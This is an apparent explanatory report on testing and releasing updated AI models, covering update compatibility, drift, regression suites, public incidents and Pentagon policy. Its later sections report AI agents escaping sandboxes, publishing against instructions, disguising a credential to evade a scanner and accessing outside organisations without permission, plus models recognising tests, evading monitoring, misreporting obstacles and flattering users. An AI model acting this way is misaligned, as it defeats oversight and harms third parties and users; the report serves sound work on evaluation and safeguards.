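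Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so they can instead calculate a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the radar example, the score is 850 out of 900, or 94 percent.

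To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game judging whether 150 objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each one. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

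After 75 objects, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, an AI model, to 85 percent. In one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. In another, it became narrower; for example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to make errors on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the workers' results, but workers with the incompatible one did worse than with no update because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

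The payments in the game made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The more accurate version was so worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, less than the cost of accepting one wrong recommendation. Bansal and colleagues chose a large penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. A more accurate but incompatible version could still be the better choice in work where mistakes do little harm, or where people have years to learn the new pattern.

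Bansal and colleagues also looked for incompatible updates using three real datasets, on criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. For each dataset, they trained a model on 200 examples and then a new version on 5,000. Accuracy rose every time, but the compatibility scores were between 40 and 76 percent. These scores probably exaggerate the problem for a mature system, because few updates multiply the training data by 25. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility, and the first part of that improvement came with little loss of accuracy.

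#### Whether users notice an update

In a later experiment on a related question, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023, *What Lies Beneath?*) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using a real facial recognition system. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a more accurate 2021 model, without telling them which.

The participants could not tell when the model had changed. They reported a change 57 percent of the time when it had changed and 62 percent of the time when it had not. They still rated the newer model's results as somewhat more accurate. A crew's impression that the software is behaving differently is therefore weak evidence of an update, but their view of the software's quality may still be useful.

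In an experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, the newer model found 76 percent of the true matches, compared with 54 percent for the old one. Of the true matches each model found, participants recognised 63 percent with the new model and 56 percent with the old one. Multiplying these shares shows that people and software together found about 48 percent of all true matches with the new model and 30 percent with the old one. This is a large improvement, although Mohanty and colleagues conclude that it was minimal. The experiment therefore does not repeat Bansal and colleagues' finding. Its participants were also new to both models, so they had no old habits to unlearn.

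In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One user found a match that the old model ranked second but the new model did not return. Keeping both versions available helped with this kind of negative flip, but it only works when users have time to compare the results.

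People may be slow to adjust their trust after a model starts making mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were correct. After it had given several wrong answers with high confidence, they became worse at judging when it was right, and began to recover only about 25 examples later. Even then, they kept betting less than they should have. In other research, cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

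Operational testers should try a new version with people who have used the old one for months. A newly trained watch team doesn't expect the software to behave like the old version, so it may do well with an update that would mislead an experienced crew. Before the release, the testers can also show the crew examples of negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), grouped by type, so the crew knows where to be more careful.

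### Why one test run is not enough

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input. Zhou (2026) explains in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that machine-learning systems often do not, so testers may have to define correct behaviour statistically. A language model typically chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday without any update.

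This randomness produces negative flips even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If testers run it twice and treat the second run as a new version, they will find about 90 negative flips and 90 positive ones. Before testing an update, they should compare the old version with itself to see how many flips occur by chance.

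Repeated runs help testers distinguish real changes in a model's answers from chance variation. If testers ask each question ten times and flag those the model gets wrong at least four times, they will flag about 1 percent of the questions it still gets right 90 percent of the time, and 83 percent of those on which its success rate has fallen to 50 percent. But testing 1,000 questions this way requires 10,000 answers, and someone has to judge them all. Testers can reduce this work by running most questions two or three times and repeating only those with suspicious results.

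Changes to the test harness, the software that runs and scores the tests, can also look like changes in the model. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a video model on 506 pairs of clips, each with one physically possible event and one impossible one. They ran each test under four settings and took the majority result. When they corrected a fault in their harness, accuracy rose only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent, but the outcomes of 11 tests changed. Eight of these went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

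Another revision to the harness raised accuracy to 51.1 percent even though the number of correct results fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended in ties, which the calculation left out. Huo and colleagues found that 214 of the 506 outcomes had changed. The model did no better than guessing on these tests, so its answers may have changed more easily than a competent model's would. Even so, a team that replaces the model and the harness together can't know which one caused a new result unless it also runs the old model with the new harness.

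### Drift that looks like a bad update

A model's performance can also drift, meaning that it changes because the inputs or surroundings have changed. An enemy may introduce a faster drone, or salt may corrode a radar antenna. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, lists worn sensors among the causes. In other cases, the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, a fishing boat's usual route becomes suspicious once smugglers start to use it.

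If drift begins around the time of an update, people may blame the new version for the drop in performance. Suppose the old version recognised 92 percent of drones in March, and the new version, installed in May, recognises 88 percent in June. If engineers had kept the old version running in shadow mode, they might have found that it recognised only 85 percent in June. Drift would then have reduced performance by seven points and the update would have restored three of them, so rolling back would lose those three points again.

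Zhou points out that companies that supply language models periodically release new versions, so a product's behaviour can change even though nobody has altered its own code. The product's owners may then look for a change in their users when the cause is the new model. They can check by running the same stored questions every day. If the results change, drift in the users' questions can't be the reason. They should also record which version of the model produced each answer, if the supplier reveals it.

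### Tests that lose their value

A set of test cases becomes less informative each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team produces 20 candidate versions, all of which would be right 90 percent of the time in real use, and tests them on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 91.8 percent on average, purely by luck. The team will select that version and report an improvement that does not exist. The effect is smaller when the versions make many of the same errors, but it accumulates over successive releases as each new version starts from the one selected in the last round.

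Developers can make a test set less reliable without meaning to. They study the failures, add similar examples to the training data and adjust the instructions until the model passes those cases. The model improves on them, but not necessarily on other cases of the same kind. Testers can measure this effect by writing new cases of similar difficulty. If a version gets 96 percent of the old cases right and 89 percent of the new ones, the old score is no longer a good guide to performance in use.

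A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Some carmakers deliberately programmed ordinary software to do this to pass emissions tests, but a learned model could develop the same behaviour without anyone intending it. Test questions often have features that real requests lack, such as tidy wording, invented names or an obvious trap, and training may reward careful answers to questions with those features. The model would then be more careful in tests than in use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

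Testers can reduce this risk by making tests resemble real work. They can replay requests from live use with private details removed, or run the new version in shadow mode. They can also present the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once made to look like an ordinary request. If the model behaves worse on the apparently ordinary request, the testers should distrust its other test results. Similar behavior on both is less informative, because the model may have recognized both as tests.

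### Models that keep learning in use

Most of these methods assume that the model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed until engineers replace it. Testers can then say exactly which version they tested, and every ship with that version has the same model. A model that learns during use has no fixed version. If it adjusts its weights every hour, it will change 168 times during a week-long test.

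Kapusta and colleagues call this kind of learning a form of "internal drift" and say it needs monitoring, periodic retesting and careful control of the system's configuration. The problem grows with the number of copies. If 12 ships each let their model learn from local conditions, the navy will soon have 12 different models. A fault on one may not exist on the others, and combining their records would mix evidence about different systems. Rollback also becomes harder, because nobody may know when the model began to go wrong.

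An opponent could also influence what the model learns. It could fly harmless drones past a ship every day, teaching the model to treat them as unimportant, and then send armed ones. A frozen model would miss this change too, but it would not become less likely to raise the alarm with each harmless flight.

With continual learning, a model aboard the ship could adapt to a new drone within hours, whereas a frozen one has to wait for the next release. Engineers can keep some of this speed by letting a copy learn while the crew uses the frozen version. At intervals they save a snapshot of the copy, test it and install it if it passes. The ship's model then stays frozen between frequent updates, and the engineers always know which version to restore.

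Engineers can also restrict what the model is allowed to change. For example, they might let it adjust only the sensitivity of an alarm, within limits they have already tested. They should test several values inside the range as well as the extremes, because a middle setting can interact badly with another part of the system.

A model with frozen weights can still behave differently over time if it stores notes about earlier conversations or retrieves answers from documents that people keep editing. Testers should save a copy of the notes and documents with each version. Otherwise, they may be unable to reproduce a failure that depended on what those contained at the time.

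### A regression suite for an AI model

Testers can't check every behaviour after an update, so they need a set of tests that is likely to expose the most harmful regressions and is cheap enough to repeat. For the drone-recognition model, a workable suite would contain four kinds of case:

- Frozen cases stay the same from one version to the next, so that testers can count flips. They should cover each type of target, sea and jamming, with extra cases for rare but dangerous situations.
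- Past failures come from faults that crews or testers have already found. Each should have several variations, because a model can learn to handle one recording without learning the general lesson.
- Hidden cases belong to a separate team, and developers see only the overall result. When a developer needs to see a hidden case to fix a fault, it joins the past failures and the team replaces it.
- Fresh cases come from recent use, with correct answers supplied by experts. They reveal drift and show whether the older cases are wearing out.

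A language model needs additional test cases for problems that a radar model does not have. Zhou, drawing partly on work with an assistant for clinical-research software, recommends testing the model with questions that have agreed answers, requests it should refuse, and attempts to extract private information, and comparing how it treats different groups of people. An assistant that explains how to use the software should also decline to recommend a treatment, even if its recommendation would be correct.

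Testers need to choose the pass marks as carefully as the test cases. A rule that the model must never fail a critical case does not suit a model whose outputs vary. Suppose testers run each of 40 critical cases ten times, and the old version passes 99 percent of the time. It would pass all 400 runs only about 2 percent of the time, so the rule would reject nearly every new version, including one identical to the old. Testers should instead set a maximum failure rate for each group of critical cases and compare it with the old version's rate. If a single failure would be intolerable, the model needs a separate safeguard, such as a simple controller that can override it.

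For the remaining cases, testers can use McNemar's test on the total and then review each negative flip. Two people can review 50 flips in about a day, and they may notice, for example, that most involve low-flying drones. They should confirm such a pattern on new cases, because people can find patterns in random errors too.

Running the whole suite after every small change would be slow, and repeated use would make the hidden test cases less useful. Huo and colleagues suggest running a small set of tests for every change to the serving software and the full set for scheduled releases. Testers can also choose which tests to run based on the kind of change.

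| What has changed | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| A filter or the serving software | Critical frozen cases and past failures |
| The model's standing instructions | All frozen cases and past failures |
| The weights, or a new version from a supplier | The whole suite, and a trial with experienced users |
| The test harness | Frozen cases on the current model, with both the old and new harness |
| The conditions of use | Fresh cases on the current model |

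If a small set of tests reveals an unexpected flip, testers should run the whole suite, because the change has affected more than expected. They also need to repeat the tests from time to time, even when nobody has reported a change. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of test evidence an expiry date, after which it no longer supports a decision to keep using the system. This is especially useful for a rented model, because the supplier may have changed it without telling anyone.

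## What has happened when AI companies updated models in public use?

AI companies often update their public models, and several have published accounts of updates that went wrong. These accounts show which faults got past which tests. But each company chose what to disclose, and outsiders can check little of it.

### A chatbot that became too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

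OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to the combined effect of several training changes. In training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of each user. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

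Before the release, the new version did well on stored tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. The small number of users who tried it in an experiment seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

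The user experiment was partly circular. Its measures of success included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of rating. Approval would probably have risen even if the answers had become more pleasing but no better.

The rollout was also too fast to catch the fault before the update reached everyone. OpenAI completed it on the second day and monitored the results for the next two days. By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

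OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases even when the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions and the user experiments look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before general release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

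### Three faults without a new model

A model's answers can also get worse when its weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that three faults in the company's serving software degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unexpectedly increased that share. It peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

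A low failure rate can affect many people because each person makes many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests fail at random, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 percent chance of at least one failure. In this case the failures were clustered, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some people had many more failures than average.

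The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally made a model put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or make obvious mistakes in computer code. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The third came from a repair to the software that chooses a model's next word. The model gives each candidate word a probability, and on some servers a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround Anthropic had installed in December 2024 for another problem happened to hide this. In late August, engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the faulty shortcut. The model could then answer a question properly on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic rolled back the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users' complaints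 about the second model matched the fault. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

Anthropic's stored tests, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups missed all of this. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the test. Another is that too few requests were misdirected to change overall scores much. If misdirected requests got the right answer 70 percent of the time and the rest 90 percent, misdirecting 0.8 percent of requests would lower overall accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about one point. Testers would have had to compare results server by server to see the difference.

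Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. The three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Fixes for the first fault reached the last of the cloud services that offer Claude on 18 September, more than six weeks after the fault began.

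Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. This is a better check than testing a separate copy, because the copy would not have received misdirected requests.

### Old instructions that came back

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X, sometimes without prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it changed some code that Grok depended on, which unexpectedly gave Grok instructions that xAI had stopped using.

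xAI staff noticed the posts the next morning, but the change remained live for about 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. By experimenting with the instructions, staff traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025) reprinted. The lines were instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. Matching the tone of a post about football is harmless, but the same instruction led Grok to answer hateful posts with more hatred.

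xAI's explanation did not mention any test that the change had passed. The fault resembles Knight Capital's, in which old code left in place began to run again after an unrelated change. Even a thorough test of Grok would have missed the fault if the testers had used the instructions they believed it had. A simpler check would be to compare the full text that the live model receives with the approved text. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions.

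### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case of 2026, in which three changes made Claude seem worse in the company's programming tool and two related products. This case did not involve a fault in a model's weights either.

| Change | In force | What the tests had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
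| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

The first change deliberately traded some reasoning for speed. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning and told users about it in the program. The tests had predicted the effect fairly well, but they could not measure how much users would mind. Anthropic reversed the decision after enough of them complained.

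The second change contained a bug. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's reasoning so the model can see why it made its earlier choices. To save time and money, engineers meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But the program deleted it again at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Tests without a long pause could not trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

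The third change was an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of tests than before. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction in its next release. Anthropic had run the original tests for several weeks without finding a problem, so they were probably too narrow rather than too short.

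Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a vague general decline, as the serving faults had in 2025. Anthropic says that users' reports of specific examples made it possible to find the causes. The continuous tests it promised in 2025 were for the systems that serve the model. Those systems worked normally, and the faults were in the product built on top of them.

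Anthropic now intends to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model separately. If a change might reduce quality, the company will hold it for a waiting period and then release it more gradually. It will have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. Many employees had been using a version meant for testing new features, so they were a poor canary group for the public version.

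### When the trial itself can do harm

Chatbots mostly affect the people who read their answers. An AI agent can also run programs, use websites and change files, so it can do harm during a test, before anyone has decided to release it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI gave its own staff limited access to the model and monitored what it did. The model often kept trying to get around the limits of its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached those limits.

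In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task based on a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to post to a public website. After searching for about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The case was fairly benign because the result was useful to them, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure, and the same would have been true of a leaked password.

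In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its access credential so the scanner would not recognise it. A safeguard that examines one action at a time can miss this because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until a user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and when it posted about the work in July 2026, it had seen no serious evasion for several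 weeks.

This is a good example of a monitored trial leading to better tests, but the evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no figures for the replays. It also tested the safeguards on the kinds of behaviour that had prompted them, so the results are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle behaviour nobody has seen yet. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, and a rating based on what it could have done would have been higher.

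#### Tests that reached other organisations

In other 2026 cases, the people affected had no connection with the company running the test. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models gained improper access to websites of US federal agencies, an Australian government health statistics portal, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that its agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems.

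The UK government's AI Security Institute also recorded unauthorised real actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, as UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports. The institute found that the setup of some tasks made the goal difficult or impossible to reach, and some agents then looked for a way outside the permitted limits. At that rate of about 8 percent, ten more runs like these would have a nearly 60 percent chance of including at least one such action. The tests were unusually demanding, and ordinary use may carry a much lower risk.

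Shadow mode assumes that a new version can do no harm while nobody acts on its output. These incidents undermine that assumption, because an agent's output is the actions it takes. Testers who block those actions can't see how the agent would have dealt with the results. If they allow the actions in an isolated environment, the test is safe only while the isolation holds, and a capable agent may look for gaps in it. Evaluating an agent therefore requires some of the same precautions as releasing one, including a control gate before the test starts, a monitor while it runs and someone with the authority to stop it.

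After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each line of work separately before allowing that work to resume. This delayed its research and came at what OpenAI calls "great cost". It also paused some training for two weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

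OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the incident with its new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point where they had breached Hugging Face. A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. An agent can still do a lot in 15 minutes, so monitoring cannot replace isolation.

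### How companies release new versions now

By November 2026, OpenAI was describing its safeguards in three stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for isolating models during research, for testing and closely monitoring them while staff use them, and for protecting against misuse at scale once the public has them. Within these stages, companies use several methods to limit the risk of a new version or predict how it will behave.

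#### Giving a few organisations access first

In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its new model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations before releasing it to ordinary subscribers.

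OpenAI has good reason to give a dangerous model first to organisations it trusts rather than to typical users. This resembles a staged rollout, but the first users are not a canary group. OpenAI can learn little from their experience about what a criminal would try, or how a lonely teenager would respond to the model's tone.

#### Replaying past conversations

Testers can get closer to ordinary use without exposing anyone to the new version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and another program looks for new kinds. After the release, OpenAI applies the same checks to live conversations and compares the results with its predictions.

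Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of difficult questions, chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in only seven. One model classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real conversations, whereas it classified traditional tests correctly almost every time.

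The exact predictions were less reliable. Half were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true rate, but the worst was too low by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use a web tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The true figure was 35.2. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method did no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, largely because many of the rates hardly changed. The method is worth the effort mainly when a new version behaves differently, and testers don't know in advance whether it will.

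OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. The method also examines one answer at a time, so it may not detect a model that slowly encourages someone's delusions over several weeks.

The same approach offers a safer way to test agents. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with a coding agent, but had another language model imitate the tools' responses so that the agent's actions had no real effects. When the imitating model had enough background information, a program could do little better than guess which sessions were real. However, a simulated tool may lack the weaknesses of a real sandbox, so this kind of trial can't show whether the agent would escape from one.

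OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see the private conversations these tests depend on, so it tried the method on 100,000 conversations from a public collection instead. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for an outsider to notice a large change.

#### Withholding a version

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had improved on earlier ones in some respects. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said in a statement quoted by Veja that the model fell short in staying within its task and permissions and in how it reported its work to users. These are faults of behaviour, so the decision fits the commitment OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode in 2025, when it released a version despite testers' doubts.

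OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report comparing the two versions. The new version did about as well as the old one on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. It was worse at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, so OpenAI adjusted it before release. Poor reporting had helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps because the fault was more serious there. Without published limits for each fault, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

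OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some forms of monitoring. thezvi argues that getting the same test scores as an earlier model therefore indicates a decline, because the new scores deserve less trust. This argument is persuasive for tests that look artificial, and it is a reason to place more value on replayed conversations and comparisons with live use.

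### Which changes require a new evaluation

AI companies also publish safety frameworks that commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm from three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. The April 2025 version applies to every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also applies when a significant change in how a model is offered, such as letting customers retrain it, makes the earlier assessment outdated.

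Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's 2024 policy, since replaced, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements. The six-month rule covered long series of small updates that met no other trigger.

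These rules apply mainly to updates that make a model more capable, and none of the faulty updates in the public cases clearly did. The new GPT-4o was more flattering, Grok had old instructions, and Claude was forgetting its reasoning. A change to instructions, filters or settings can make a model behave much worse without making it more capable, so these rules would usually allow it. New tools are a partial exception under OpenAI's framework, because connecting a model to the internet could count as a significant change in how OpenAI offers it, but OpenAI decides what is significant.

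Later documents do not clearly close this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after release, and can draw on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. It does not say which changes require a new assessment. When OpenAI (2026) announced this document in May, it said that its approach was still founded on the Preparedness Framework, but by August it was rewriting that framework.

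The companies set out their firmest rules for small changes in accounts of their own failures. Anthropic's promise to test every change to Claude Code's instructions and OpenAI's promise to block releases over bad behaviour are both more specific than a capability threshold. But a company can drop a promise in a blog post more quietly than one in a formal policy. Both companies could add a short rule to their frameworks requiring at least a small set of regression tests for any change to a model's instructions, safeguards or tools.

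### Whether users have agreed to be tested on

Gradual release has revealed faults that every earlier test missed. Users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o, the serving faults and the bug in Claude Code. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to withdraw. However, its own example involved employees, who, unlike most of the public, can find out that a model is experimental and complain to the people who built it.

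OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. The people in the earlier user experiment may not have known they were comparing versions. OpenAI describes their number as small, but even 1 percent of 500 million weekly users would be five million people. Many users sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, and OpenAI acknowledges that the faulty version raised concerns about mental health. Agreeing to a company's general terms is poor evidence that someone in distress accepted that risk.

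Some users have asked for more control over updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user called Ben wanted to see a list of changes before each update and be able to defer or decline it. This is a reasonable request, and companies often let business customers stay on a fixed version for a time. But a company can't keep every version running indefinitely, and users who decline an update miss its fixes.

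Asking for consent can also make the evidence less representative. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may enjoy a new personality that would harm someone more vulnerable. OpenAI replays conversations only from people who allow it to use their data, so the tests may represent everyone else less well. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Respecting people's choices is worth this loss, but the company then has to look for other ways to detect harm to people the tests underrepresent.

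In practice, a company that sets the default decides which setting most people use, even when they can change it. When Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasons by default, it told users how to restore the old setting and later made the option more visible, but most kept the new default.

How much consent a company needs should depend on what the update could do. A fix to the software that runs the model needs only a public note. If an update changes how a model responds to people in distress, the company should announce it, test it first on informed volunteers, and then release it to others slowly enough to notice any harm. If its own testers have doubts about an update, the company should not test it on users without their knowledge.

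None of this protects people who don't use the product. The operators of the Australian health portal had not agreed to any terms, and their government criticised OpenAI for reporting the incident almost three months late, according to UA.News. A company can't ask permission from everyone an escaped agent might reach, so it has to keep the agent isolated and, if that fails, warn those affected at once.

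## Can armed forces replace AI models during operations?

In 2026 the US military replaced the language model behind much of its classified work while staff were using it. Outsiders can't judge how well the change went, because almost no test results are public. Pentagon policy sets a deadline for adopting new models, but its most detailed rules on testing AI don't cover the kind of model the deadline applies to.

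### The 30-day rule and the test manual

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from AI companies so the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat deployment within that time as a primary criterion when choosing a model. Hegseth also named testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

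The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but many detailed rules exist only in the department's own manuals. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For a system like the destroyer's drone-recognition model, it has four requirements that matter for updates:

- The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new testing after the system is in service.
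- The programme must monitor the system for changes in its design or surroundings that may call for another test.
- Testers must keep some test data from the developers, including examples unlike the training data.
- Testers must help the programme detect drift quickly and return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which writes text or makes images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department planned to add them once test procedures for them had matured. The manual therefore hardly overlaps with the 30-day rule, which covers public language models. The drone-recognition model falls under the manual but not the rule, because no company releases it to the public. Some systems contain both a recognition model and a language model, so a programme could test the first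 under the manual and the second without it.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president also told the military to deploy new models within a month, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. The reliability and control of AI was one of the memorandum's four aims, but it did not name an office to check them or provide money for the work. The manual's exclusion may not last, since DOT&E has promised to overhaul its test manuals.

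*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer instruction that sets a minimum standard. From 8 September 2026, each part of the department must verify that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and must keep monitoring it in operation. But each part also decides what its own uses require, so the organisation that wants a new model can set the test the model has to pass.

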